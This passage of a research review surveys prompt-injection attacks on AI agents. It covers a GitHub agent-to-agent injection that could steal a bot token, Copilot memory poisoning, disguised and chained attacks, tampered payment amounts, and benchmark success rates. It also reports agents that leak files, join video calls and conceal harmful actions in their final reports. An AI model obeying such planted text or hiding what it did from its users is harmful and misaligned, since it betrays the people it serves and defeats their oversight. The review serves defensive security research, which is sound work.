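In step 3, the triage agent ignored Lisichkin's early attempts because its system prompt instructions were to apply the project's contribution guidelines. It complied once he presented the comment as part of those guidelines. *Mind the Web* calls this kind of disguise task-aligned injection.

In the notation of Ying and colleagues, the payload enters the triage agent's context $C_t$, and the agent responds with a tool call $T_t$ that posts the comment. If $I_u'$ is the second agent's query, the text travels as

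$$C_t \oplus \delta_{\mathrm{ind}} \;\longrightarrow\; T_t \;\longrightarrow\; I_u'.$$

The attack is indirect for the triage agent and direct for the Gemini agent. Training the Gemini agent to ignore instructions in pull requests would not have stopped it, because the attacker's instructions arrived as the agent's prompt. The check in step 4 correctly identified the account that posted the comment, but it couldn't show that the text came from an outsider. Stricter authentication would have identified the same account.

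Lisichkin ran this chain in his own replica of the repository. The second agent revealed which tools it had, and its settings did not limit the commands it could run. An attacker could use the agent to steal a GitHub token, a credential that allowed changes to issues and pull requests but not to the code.

He then worked out how to use the token to disguise a malicious pull request as an approved one. The attacker would wait until a collaborator had commented on the malicious pull request, then open a second one containing the injection. With the stolen permissions, the attacker could rewrite the collaborator's comment to make it look like a request for an automated review, post a favourable review from the bot and change the labels to match. The attacker would still have to fool a maintainer into merging the code.

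Pillar describes this as the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in production. The flaw was in a live system, but the evidence that the whole attack worked comes from the replica. Another researcher had already made the live triage agent post a harmless marker, which is evidence that the first half of the attack works there. Lisichkin also gave Google a log of other people's injection attempts, but he doesn't report that any reached the second agent.

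Google hardened the repository and credited Pillar, but it paid no reward for this report, reasoning that an attacker would still have needed to deceive a maintainer.

Soon after the discovery, the ADK team added two more workflows with the same weakness. One analysed issues from outside users and could comment as adk-bot. The other wrote code to fix an issue when a trusted person posted a particular command. An attacker could plant text in an issue that made the first workflow post the command that triggered the second.

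The second agent could reach adk-bot's long-lived access token and a Google Cloud key. Its developers had restricted it to two programs, Git and GitHub's command-line tool, but Git can launch other programs, so an attacker could run almost anything. In a recorded demonstration, Lisichkin stole the token by planting an issue. He could not determine whether the token would have let an attacker change the main code directly.

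Google had removed these workflows by 2 July and confirmed the fix on 21 July. It rated the danger lower than it otherwise would have because code had to pass a further internal review before entering Google's codebase.

Text can also change channels within a single agent if it has a memory. In another part of CoSnitch, the victim asked Copilot to summarize a web page, and hidden text on the page made Copilot save an instruction to its permanent memory. The instruction arrived as an observation, but Copilot could load it in every later conversation as guidance on how to serve the user. To remove it, the victim would have to find and delete the entry in the memory settings, since changing the password would not erase it.

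### Whether the attacker needs access to the agent

One could object that direct injection assumes an unrealistic degree of access to the agent. The attacker in *Mind the Web* cannot directly alter the user's task and can only place content where the agent may read it, such as in a product review or an advertisement. The paper contrasts this with work by Kumar and colleagues, in which the user gives the agent harmful instructions.

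The objection holds for the colleague at the unlocked computer, who needs to be in the building or have a login. It partly holds for Claude for Chrome, because the attacker must first get a rogue extension into the victim's browser. With an unprotected chat gateway, the attacker would need much less, perhaps only a phone number.

An attacker who uses a link or pasted text doesn't need the victim's password or any software on the victim's computer, because the victim puts the text in the task channel. But each victim has to click the link or paste the text, which limits how far the attack can spread. By comparison, one comment on a popular page can reach every agent that reads it.

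The objection is weakest for public workflows. Opening an issue or a pull request requires no more access than posting a product review, and the workflow then delivers the text to the agent without a victim's help. In the ADK case, someone with only the capabilities that *Mind the Web* assumes for its attacker could have gotten the agent to accept an order as a maintainer's.

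## How instructions in web pages, files and screens redirect an agent

An indirect attacker doesn't need a victim to click a link or a workflow that copies text into a prompt, because the agent finds the attacker's text during its own work. Suppose a fraudster wants the company's payment records. In the invoice run, the attack could go like this:

1. Overnight, the fraudster emails the company a message that looks like a supplier's invoice. One line in it asks any AI agent that opens the message to send last year's payment records to an outside address.
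2. In the morning, the manager asks the agent to pay Marlow Print. The request contains only the manager's words.
3. The agent searches the inbox for the invoice and opens the fraudster's message by mistake. The next screenshot puts the message into the model's context.
4. The model chooses its next action. It now has a user task from the manager and an attacker task from the email. It may ignore the email, abandon the payment or do both jobs.
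5. If it takes up the attacker task, it uses the manager's own files and mail program to carry it out.

*Mind the Web* divides such an attack into injection, perception, interpretation and execution. The attacker acts only during injection. After that, the outcome depends on where the agent goes and how the model interprets the text, and the attacker usually can't observe either.

The attacker also has to guess what users will ask for. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who posts harmful steps in a forum thread about installing a program, expecting agents to visit the thread when their users want that program. Researchers usually pair each planted text with a user task that suits it, so their success rates cover only cases where the attacker has guessed well, which real attackers will often fail to do.

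### Three conditions for success

An indirect attack succeeds only if the agent sees the text, follows it and is able to complete the action. The attack success rate is the product of three probabilities:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{see}) \times P(\text{follow} \mid \text{see}) \times P(\text{complete} \mid \text{follow}).$$

In the invoice run, the attack fails if the agent goes straight to Marlow Print's message and never sees the fraudster's text, if it sees the text but recognizes the trick, or if it falls for the trick but can't find the payment records. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect either good judgement or clumsiness.

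Liao and colleagues noticed this when GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, often failed to reach the page that held their attack. In some later tests, a script placed the agent directly on the page with the planted text. In others, the agent started at the beginning of the task and had to find the page itself.

Some attacks cross from the web to the user's computer. One test environment for these attacks combines a virtual machine running Ubuntu, a Linux operating system, with private copies of three web services: a file-sharing site, a forum and a workplace chat program. The user asks the agent for help with a task such as installing software, and the instructions for the task are on one of these services. The attacker can add text only where the service accepts it, such as in a comment, a message or a shared file. There, the attacker claims that a harmful step is necessary for the task. If the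 agent accepts this claim, it may delete a system file, shut down a service or send one of the user's private files to the attacker.

The benchmark pairs 9 user tasks with 24 attacker tasks. Each pair has four versions, because the user's request can be vague or specific and the attacker's text can be ordinary language or code, for a total of 864 cases. A program checks whether the harm occurred, and an attack counts as successful if it works in at least one of three runs. A language model separately judges whether the agent tried to carry out the attacker's task.

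When runs started on the page with the planted text, GPT-4o carried out 66.2% of the attacks and attempted 92.5%. The computer-use version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet carried out 42.9% and attempted 64.4%. OpenAI's Operator carried out the smallest share, 7.6%.

Much of Operator's advantage came from the software around the model, which asks the user to confirm important actions and warns about suspected injections. The researchers counted an attack as blocked when these checks interrupted it. When they instead approved everything, as an inattentive user might, the attack success rate rose to 30.9%. The pause before payment in the invoice run offers the same protection if the manager reads the screen.

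Success depended heavily on the type of harm. No agent stole a file through the forum or the file-sharing site, although GPT-4o tried to in 73% of cases on one and 88% on the other. Deleting a file takes a single command, but stealing one requires the agent to find it, copy its contents and post them somewhere. The attempts failed because the agents lacked the skill to complete these steps.

Better agents don't have this limitation. For runs where agents had to find the page, Liao and colleagues used 50 cases that had produced the highest success rates earlier and added newer models. They also checked how each run ended. The table regroups their counts under the three conditions.

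| Agent | Saw the text | Followed it, having seen it | Completed the attack, having followed it | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, with every check approved | 39 of 50 | 23 of 39 | 21 of 23 | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35 of 50 | 32 of 35 | 25 of 32 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 39 of 50 | 30 of 39 | 24 of 30 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 of 46 | 39 of 44 | 38 of 39 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 25 of 25 | 50% |

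Attacks succeeded at the same rate against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, but for different reasons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed nearly every attack it saw, but it often failed to reach the attack text or to complete the attack. Opus 4.6 always reached the text and completed every attack it followed, but it identified half of the attacks as malicious and refused them. Opus 4.5 was similarly capable but detected only three attacks, which explains its 83% attack success rate.

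An agent that gets better at its job thus becomes easier to exploit unless it also gets better at recognizing attacks. The 83% comes from 50 cases that the researchers selected because attacks had worked best in them, so it is not an estimate for ordinary use. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet started those cases on the page with the planted text, every attack succeeded.

### Where the text can be

A computer-use agent's design determines where it can encounter an attacker's text. Some browser agents read a page's underlying code, while others look only at screenshots. An agent that sees only screenshots will miss an instruction hidden in the code, and one that reads only the code will miss text drawn inside an image. Agents that use both methods are exposed to both kinds of text.

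In one attack from *Mind the Web*, the researchers posted an image in a travel site's comments. Text in the image suggested that refreshing the page would make more content appear. OpenOperator, a browser agent that uses screenshots as well as page code, kept refreshing for several minutes until it crashed.

An agent can also read the accessibility tree, a structured list of the items on a screen that exists mainly for screen-reading software. Liao and colleagues found that agents using the tree fell for fewer attacks, but that using it could make them worse at their legitimate tasks.

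Researchers disagree about whether to include pop-ups among these attacks. Liao and colleagues exclude them because an outsider normally can't change the layout of someone else's site. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) includes them because an attacker can buy an advertisement or run a shop page on a large platform. Each assumption seems reasonable for some sites. A bank is unlikely to show a stranger's pop-up next to its payment form, but a news site may sell space for one.

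The fraudster could also put the instruction in a file, such as a PDF attached to an email or a shared spreadsheet of suppliers. In *WebTrap*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) attack agents that browse folders, reading directory names, file names and "readme" notes to find what they need. An agent that doesn't use a screen is also exposed, because a function that fetches an email returns whatever the sender wrote.

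Cao and colleagues focus on text that appears on the screen. Their benchmark, VPI-Bench, has 306 cases on imitations of five platforms: Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. The attack is a pop-up on the first three, a chat message on Messenger and an email on the email service. A person would usually notice it, so the researchers assume the user has delegated the task and isn't watching. The attacker might want the agent to leak private data, change something on the user's computer, or both.

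VPI-Bench tested eight agents. Two used Anthropic's computer-use software, which controls the whole machine, and six used Browser Use, an open-source program that controls only a browser. The agents either received a link to the page with the attack or started there, so VPI-Bench gives little evidence about whether an agent would come across the attack on its own. Three language models voted on whether each agent had attempted and completed the attacker's task. The votes matched human labels in 98% of cases for attempts and 95% for completions.

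The table gives the success rates for four of the eight agents, in percent.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer use | 4.4 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 51.3 | 44.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer use | 31.7 | 36.7 | 16.7 | 46.2 | 37.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Browser Use | 100.0 | 98.3 | 96.5 | 16.7 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5, Browser Use | 96.5 | 84.2 | 96.5 | 76.7 | 50.0 |

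Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed the instructions in almost every pop-up when it ran inside Browser Use, but completed at most 37% of those attacks inside Anthropic's software. Cao and colleagues credit Anthropic's extra layer of protection. That protection can't fully explain the gap, because on Messenger the agent that had it did worse, at 46.2% against 16.7%. The two groups of agents also faced different cases, so the table doesn't show how much the surrounding software contributed.

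The computer-use agents were more vulnerable to messages than to pop-ups. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognized about two thirds of the attacks on Booking and the BBC, but neither computer-use agent recognized more than 16% of those in email. Liao and colleagues found a similar pattern, with attacks in chat messages working better than those in forum comments or shared files. They suggest that agents trust direct messages more, and that sending data is normal in a chat program. An inbox is also full of legitimate requests from other people, so one more request looks less out of place there than a pop-up on a news site asking for a bank document.

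Neither benchmark isolates the effect of the surface, because the user tasks and attacks changed along with it. Isolating that effect requires tests that put the same instruction on different surfaces.

Cao and colleagues found no consistent effect of when the agent saw the attack during a task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more vulnerable to messages it reached later, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more vulnerable to messages in its first screenshot.

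The user's task mattered much more. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 96.67% of the attacks in the inbox when asked to reply to emails, but 16.67% when asked only to summarize them. An agent that is already sending messages may treat sending one more as part of the task.

### How the attacker task relates to the user task

An attacker can exploit this by making the attacker's task resemble the user's. Attackers' tasks range from ones unrelated to the user's task to ones that differ from it by a single number.

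#### An open override

The simplest attack is an instruction that isn't disguised as part of the agent's task. In the invoice run, an email might contain an instruction to ignore the payment and forward the whole inbox. The manager didn't ask for that, so the agent should notice the conflict.

Jiang and colleagues measured how often such attacks work against agents that use tools but not a screen. They planted one message that told the agent to put the attacker's task first. The message succeeded in 81.9% of cases against the open model Qwen-3 and 62.5% against GPT-4o, but in only 2.1% against GPT-5.1 and never against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Not all newer models were this resistant, and Gemini 3 Flash obeyed the message in 41.0% of cases.

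The zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 also doesn't show that the model is immune to indirect injection. Its computer-use version carried out 60% of the attacks on Liao and colleagues' 50 selected tasks. Those attacks also opened by insisting on their importance, but then explained why the user's task required the harmful step.

#### Guidance that seems to help

In a task-aligned injection, the planted text looks like advice for doing the user's task better. A fraudster might send an email claiming that the invoice on the screen is out of date and that the current version is on another site, with a link to it. The manager's agent is still trying to pay Marlow Print, but it follows the link to a page that the fraudster controls.

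The *Mind the Web* researchers tested this method on a travel site they had built. They posted comments on it and gave four browser agents ordinary tasks, such as summarizing the page. One comment claimed that the agent could get a more complete summary by joining an online meeting. One agent, Do Browser, joined the researchers' video call with the user's camera and microphone on, and said it did so to get a better summary.

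Besides switching on a camera, the attacks stole passwords and local files, posted to the user's Twitter account and made agents return false summaries. The researchers also tested Browser Use with several models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, running each combination of attack and model 20 times. Attacks that stopped the agent from working or sent it to another site succeeded in 90–100% of trials, and attacks that stole files or posted on social media succeeded in 80–100%.

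These rates are probably higher than an ordinary attacker could expect, because the researchers controlled the site, chose tasks that led the agent straight to their comments, and sometimes reworded the more complex attacks to suit a particular model. The models they named date from 2024 and early 2025.

Operator raised fewer warnings and asked for confirmation less often when the planted text recommended an action than when it commanded one. This may be because its safeguards checked for commands, while task-aligned text is phrased as advice.

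The user's wording also mattered. Operator was reluctant to post a comment without asking first, but it posted one without asking when the user said they were going for coffee and wanted the agent to handle everything. Operator applied this permission, which the user meant only for the summary, to the attacker's addition too.

#### A chain of plausible steps

Some attacker tasks are too far from the user's job for one piece of advice to connect them, but the attacker could connect them in stages. For example, paying an invoice doesn't normally involve giving someone access to the company's files. An email could say that the invoice needs a reference number from a linked document, and the document could say that the number is available only after the supplier's accountant has joined the shared folder. The agent would then invite the "accountant", who is the attacker, in order to finish the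 payment.

In one example of what Jiang and colleagues call task injection, the user asks an agent to read a web page, and the attacker wants the agent to change who has access to a company's chat workspace in Slack. Text on the page instructs the agent to look for two codes in an inbox. A message in the inbox directs it to another address, where a fake error report presents the Slack changes as the repair.

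One language model plans the chain, another writes the text, and a third judges whether the attack has worked. The attacking model revises its text in response to what the agent does, over up to five turns. The table compares this method with the single open message.

| Agent's model | One open message | Chain of steps | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 50.7% | 86.8% | 36.1 |
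| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% | 19.4 |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% | 17.4 |
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% | 11.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |

The chain made the largest relative difference for GPT-5.1, which had rejected almost all of the open messages. The comparison probably overstates what a fraudster could do, because someone who plants text in an email and a document usually can't watch the agent and rewrite the document before the agent opens it. But the extra turns helped more than the rewriting did, according to Jiang and colleagues, so a fixed chain might keep part of the advantage.

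Liu and colleagues propose a chain of instructions that an attacker can plant in advance, in at most three places. At the first, the attacker only suggests where the agent should go next and mentions nothing harmful. At the second, the attacker presents their task as something the agent must finish before it can complete the user's job. At the third, the attacker tells the agent to do that task and then go back to what it was doing.

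Their definition of success requires this return. They describe a run as a path $\tau$ through pages or folders, with $v_{i:j}$ for the places the agent visits from step $i$ to step $j$. $V_U$ is the area where the user's task takes place, and $V_R$ is a restricted area where the agent can carry out the attacker's goal $g_a$. An attack counts only if there are times $t_1 < t_2 < t_3$ for which

$$v_{0:t_1},\, v_{t_2:t_3} \subseteq V_U, \quad v_{t_1:t_2} \cap V_R \neq \varnothing, \quad C_{g_a}(\tau_{t_1:t_2}) = 1, \quad C_{g_u}(\tau) = 1.$$

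Here $C_g$ is 1 if the agent achieves goal $g$, and $g_u$ is the user's goal. The agent has to leave the user's area, finish the attacker's task, then return and complete the user's task.

In the invoice run, the manager would see a correct payment to Marlow Print and have no reason to check anything else. Utility would be perfect even though the attack had succeeded, so a high utility score during an attack isn't evidence that the agent was safe.

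In a preliminary experiment, Liu and colleagues planted a single instruction and ran each setting 50 times. Some agents followed the instruction and then resumed their original task. They did so less often when the instruction required several steps, so the full method spreads its text along the agent's route.

#### Tampering with the task itself

An attacker doesn't need to give the agent a separate task if changing the user's task is profitable enough. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, call this task tampering. The agent performs the kind of action the user asked for, but the attacker's text changes an amount, a recipient or the content of a message.

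Suppose the manager asks the agent to pay Marlow Print the amount recorded in the company's purchase ledger, which is £1,240. Marlow Print claims in an email that £1,420 is due. If the agent pays £1,420, it has still used the right tool to pay the right supplier for the right order. Someone comparing its actions with the manager's request would find the error only by looking up the amount in the ledger.

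Zhang and colleagues define an attack by the authority of its source. Text is an indirect prompt injection if it tries to influence a decision that its author has no right to make, whether or not it contains an instruction. Each of their cases meets three conditions:

- The attacker controls something the agent reads during the task, and writes it without inside knowledge.
- The user's request settles the decision, or names a record or procedure that settles it, and the attacker wants a different result.
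- Accepting the attacker's text would cause a specific harm.

The second condition makes the ledger important. In the original invoice run, the manager asked the agent to pay the emailed invoice, which let Marlow Print set the amount. If Marlow Print overcharged, Zhang and colleagues would call the false figure misinformation rather than injection. The agent would need independent evidence to discover the overcharge, since nothing in its instructions contradicts the email.

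The attacker can justify the same wrong payment in different ways. Zhang and colleagues distinguish six, based on which of the agent's beliefs the text is meant to change. Their example is a buyer who wants an inflated refund, and the table applies the six ways to the invoice. The last column gives the average success rate across five models with no added defence.

| Belief that the text targets | What the email might claim | Average success |
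|---|---|---|
| The objective | The agent should pay £1,420 | 15.0% |
| The rule for deciding | Company policy adds a handling fee to each invoice | 21.2% |
| The consequences of an action | Paying less will stop the next delivery | 13.7% |
| The available actions | The bank will reject a smaller payment | 19.0% |
| The meaning of something on the screen | The ledger's figure leaves out tax | 12.4% |
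| The current state of affairs | The approved total is now £1,420 | 18.6% |

Only the claim about the objective resembles the orders that most benchmarks test, and false rules, limits and facts all worked better. The differences are a few percentage points, so no one kind of claim is clearly much stronger than the rest, but a test that uses only orders would miss attacks that work at least as well.

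The benchmark has 90 cases, set in a company's internal systems, a software project and an online marketplace. The average attack success rate was 17.0%, including attacks that combine several kinds of claim, and ranged from 11.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for DeepSeek V3.1. The benchmark covers tool-using agents that don't use a screen, so the results may not carry over to agents that read screenshots.

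These numbers are lower than those in *Mind the Web*, but Zhang and colleagues always tell the agent which source to trust, and the correct answer is always available. Many real requests are vaguer. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is notable because the model had resisted both attacks in the comparison by Jiang and colleagues. The tests differ in many ways, but they suggest that a model that has learned to reject instructions from untrusted sources can still believe factual claims from them.

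When Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted a false objective, it explicitly identified manipulation 69.2% of the time. It did so least often when the text misstated a fact or the meaning of something the model saw. In most such cases, the model presumably followed the designated record without realizing anyone was trying to deceive it.

### When the attacker must also hide the attack

If the agent mentions the harm in its final report, the user may notice it and reverse it. After a successful attack on the invoice run, the manager would want to know that the agent had sent the payment records to an outside address, but a careful attacker would want the agent to report only that it had paid Marlow Print.

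Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, studied attacks that do both. They ran a public competition with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Eight of the 41 scenarios were for computer-use agents. These used simple web pages, such as a booking system or a screen for approving requests, with the attacker's text in a sidebar, an advertisement or a similar place.

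Each scenario began with a conversation the organizers had written, and the participant filled in the attacker's text near the end, so the agent always saw it. A program then checked whether the agent had carried out a specified harmful action, and in most scenarios a language model checked whether the agent's final reply revealed the attack. Seven scenarios used only the program, so attacks there could succeed without being concealed.

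In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to look for urgent emails, and an attacker controls a marketing message in the inbox. Text in that message makes the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user receives a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

Dziemian and colleagues left four trial scenarios out of their main results, which cover 37. Success rates differed by setting:

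| Setting | Scenarios in the full set | Successful attempts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 18 | 4.82% | 4.68–4.96% |
| Computer use | 8 | 3.13% | 2.96–3.31% |
| Coding | 15 | 2.51% | 2.41–2.62% |

Some models failed more often in computer use than in tool use, although computer use was not the weakest setting on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 16.2% of computer-use attempts and 8.9% of tool-use attempts. Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model overall, failed in 1.1% and 0.6%, respectively. A model's failure rate in tool use is therefore a poor predictor of its failure rate in computer use.

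The concealment requirement lowers all of these figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts across all settings, and about half of those attempts also met the requirements for its final reply. This gives its reported success rate of 8.5%. When Opus 4.5 carried out a harmful action, its final reply met the requirements less than a quarter of the time.

Participants also found attacks that needed only small changes to work in other scenarios and on other models. One family of attacks used text stating that the agent was inside a simulation, along with a fake control panel. Versions of it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attack that works on a strong model will probably work on many others. When the organizers later replayed a selection of successful attacks on every model, the 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time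 on each of the others, while none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open model, succeeded on Opus 4.5.

Attacks on Opus 4.5 in computer-use tasks succeeded 1.1% of the time in the competition, but 83% of the time in the tests by Liao and colleagues, which were set up differently. The competition's rate covered every attempt, including beginners' failed experiments, and an attack usually counted as a success only if the agent also hid what it had done. Liao and colleagues used attacks they already knew to be effective, on tasks where the user had asked for help from the page that contained the attack. The competition's participants did have the advantage of reading the whole conversation before writing their text. They found at least one successful attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, so a rate of about 1% per attempt offers limited protection against someone who can keep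 trying.

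## Threat models and attack categories in the research

The two success rates for Claude Opus 4.5 differ partly because they were measured under different assumptions about the attacker. A threat model states these assumptions, and a success rate is hard to interpret without one.

### What a threat model has to state

A threat model should specify who the attacker is, which inputs they can write to, what they know about the user's task and the agent's model, what they want, and who is harmed if they succeed.

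*A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025) gives a fairly complete example of a threat model. The researchers work at Microsoft and mainly tested OpenAI's Operator. Their attacker is remote and can control web pages, linked files, interface layouts and the output of outside tools, but can't alter the agent's software or model. The agent runs in a session where the user has already logged in, and it doesn't ask them to log in again between tasks. The attacker might want to make an unauthorized payment, steal data, plant something in the agent's memory or run their own code.

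Their threat model doesn't cover what the attacker knows about the user's task, and that knowledge can matter a lot. An attacker who knows that the office manager pays Marlow Print every month can write a more convincing fake invoice than one who has to guess.

The table applies all five points to the invoice run.

| Case | Attacker | What they can write to | What they know | What they might want | Who is harmed |
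|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The agent's authorized user | The task channel | The whole task, and how the agent responds | A forged invoice for a customer | The customer |
| Outsider in the task channel | Someone who gets text into the manager's request | Part or all of the request | The whole task if they wrote all of it; otherwise they may have to guess | A payment to their own account | The manager and the company |
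| Planted content | Someone who can send email or post where the agent reads | The observation channel | Usually little about the task, and they can't watch the agent | Last year's payment records | The manager and the company |
| Poisoned tools or memory | A tool's operator, a skill's author, or someone whose text the agent saves | Tool descriptions, skills or stored notes | What people generally use the tool for | A copy of every future invoice | Anyone who relies on the tool or memory |
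| Hostile software on the same machine | The maker of a malicious program that the manager installed | The screen and perhaps open web pages | Possibly what is on the screen and when the agent acts | A click on the wrong button | The manager and the company |

One attack can fit several categories. In the attack on Google's ADK repository, the triage agent encountered the attacker's text in planted content, but the second agent received it through the task channel.

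The attacker may also be someone the system trusts. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, describe an email assistant that trusts messages from inside the company. A hostile employee could send it the same instruction as an outside fraudster, and a defence that restricted only untrusted email would let the employee's message through.

### Poisoned tools and memory

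An agent usually reads the descriptions of its tools before it starts work, so whoever writes a description can put an instruction in it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) gives the example of a malicious server that connects to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for adding outside tools. The server looks like an ordinary tool provider, but hidden instructions in its descriptions make the agent leak data.

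Skills have a similar weakness. Chang and colleagues describe a case in which an attacker added an instruction in invisible Unicode characters to a legitimate skill from OpenAI's curated collection. A person reading the file would see nothing unusual, but Claude read the instruction and ran the attacker's command. They classify this as an indirect attack from a trusted source. It could count as direct task injection under the working definition, because the user had invoked the skill and the agent treated its contents as part of the job.

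In memory poisoning, the attacker gets the agent to save something that will influence its later work. One attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot used an ordinary-looking document about Albert Einstein. When the user asked for a summary, Copilot gave a correct one and asked whether it was helpful. Either answer made Copilot store a malicious instruction, which affected later replies that contained the user's secrets.

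An attacker can get malicious records into an agent's memory without planting a document. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a method called MINJA, in which the attacker only sends the agent normal queries. The records got into memory in 98.2% of attempts, and the attack success rate was 76.8%. The attacker's text enters through the task channel of the attacker's own session, and the victim is presumably someone who later uses the same memory. The tests covered shopping, medical records and exam questions, so the rates may not carry over to an agent that operates a whole computer.

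Chu sorts 116 papers by seven layers of an agent, such as its memory and tools, and by four timescales, from attacks within a single model call to attacks built into the model's training. Chu objects to sorting attacks by type because this hides which component is at fault and how long an attack takes to work. For example, a system that scans today's emails won't find a malicious note that the agent saved last month. No benchmark in the survey tested attacks that last across sessions. Chang and colleagues examine one such attack, Trojan Hippo, in which the attacker's text stays dormant until the user makes a related request in a later session.

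### How the main schemes classify a direct attack

A manager who pastes a copied invoice template naming a stranger's account into the agent's prompt is the innocent user in a direct attack. The main classification schemes treat this case very differently.

OS-Harm, a 2025 benchmark by Kuntz and colleagues, has 150 tasks for computer-use agents, divided into three categories. In misuse, the user asks for something harmful. In injection, a third party plants instructions in the agent's environment. In model misbehaviour, the agent makes an unsafe mistake during an ordinary task, with no attacker involved.

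Agent Security Bench (2024) separates attacks into direct injection, indirect injection, memory poisoning and backdoors (hidden triggers that make an agent misbehave). Li and colleagues report that it tested 16 types of attack on 13 models, and that the highest average success rate was 84.3%. The models are now old, but researchers still use similar categories.

| Scheme | What it sorts by | Where the attack on the manager goes |
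|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm | Whether the user, a third party or the model causes the harm | No clear category |
| Agent Security Bench | How the attacker reaches the agent | Direct injection |
| Chen and colleagues | Whether the threat starts inside or outside the agent, then the type of attack | Direct injection |
| Jones and colleagues | A mixture of techniques, weaknesses and consequences | No clear category |
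| Chang and colleagues | Nine properties of an indirect attack | Out of scope |

A tester who saw only the final request might classify it as misuse under OS-Harm's categories, even though the manager is the victim. Li and colleagues' scheme has the same gap. They distinguish a user who explicitly requests harm from malicious content in the environment. They file Agent Security Bench under indirect injection and memory risks, so its direct attacks are missing from their count of what benchmarks cover.

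Chen and colleagues come closer to recognizing an attacker who isn't the user. They list eight threats from inside the agent, such as hallucination and slow responses, and eight from outside. They define direct injection as adversarial commands in the user's input and attribute it to a "malicious attacker", but they attribute the use of agents to hack websites to a "malicious user". However, they put direct and indirect injection in a single row of their table and match defences to that row, so a reader can't tell which kind of injection a given defence covers.

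The seven classes in the Microsoft study are:

- deceptive interfaces
- running an attacker's code
- exposure of the agent's reasoning
- bypassing human approval
- indirect prompt injection
- confusion between the agent's identity and the user's
- harmful content or inferences

These classes overlap. In one of the study's cases, an indirect injection leads the agent to run an attacker's code, so the attack belongs to two classes. The class closest to the direct attack on the manager is identity, which covers systems that can't distinguish an agent's actions from its user's. For example, a bank can't tell whether the manager or the agent made a payment. None of the seven classes describes the problem in the direct attack, where the agent can't tell whether the manager or a stranger wrote the request.

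Chang and colleagues propose the most detailed scheme. They classify each indirect attack by nine questions with two possible answers each, which gives $2^9 = 512$ combinations.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Does the system trust the source? | Untrusted or trusted |
| How many pieces of attacker text does the attack need? | One or several |
| Can the user see the text? | Visible or hidden |
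| Could a person understand it directly? | Yes, or only after decoding or translation |
| Does it depend on a condition? | Unconditional or conditional |
| Does it aim to change the agent's memory or settings? | No or yes |
| Is it about the user's topic? | Off-topic or on-topic |
| What does it aim to change? | Which actions the agent takes, or only the content of its actions and answers |
| What happens to the user's task? | The attacker disrupts it or preserves it |

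An agent asked to pay £1,240 might read either of two emails containing indirect prompt injections. One asks it to send out last year's payment records, which is off-topic and adds an action but leaves the payment intact. The other tells it to pay £1,420 instead, which is on-topic and changes only a number but makes the user's task fail. A defence that checked only for unexpected tool use could catch the theft of the records but would miss the overpayment.

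Several of these answers depend on what the user asked for, and Chang and colleagues treat the user's instructions as the authorized task. A direct attack makes those instructions an unreliable standard, especially in a case like Reprompt, where the attacker wrote the whole request.

### Harmless requests that lead to harm

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice danger when the user's request is harmless. Its benchmark, OS-Blind, has 300 handmade tasks on an Ubuntu desktop, covering eight applications and 12 kinds of harm. In 159 tasks, the danger is already in the environment, for instance on a phishing site the agent has to visit. In the other 141, the agent causes the harm by carrying out the task, for example by forwarding a document that contains secret credentials.

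The researchers ran each task three times and counted an attack as successful if at least one run caused harm. Opening a phishing site didn't count, but submitting personal details there did. A language model judged most tasks against written descriptions of the harmful actions, and its verdicts agreed closely with those of human experts.

Every open model tested caused harm on more than 90% of tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on 73.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 on 48.0%. These figures count a task if any of three runs caused harm, so they are higher than single-run rates would be. However, Opus 4.5 caused harm in all three runs on 89 tasks, about 30% of the total.

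Fifty OS-Blind tasks do use injection, through pop-ups with misleading text that a model writes to fit the agent's current task. Sonnet 4.5 trusted the pop-up in 94% of these tasks and Opus 4.5 in 44%. Without these tasks, their overall rates would be 68.8% and 48.8%, so injection doesn't explain the result.

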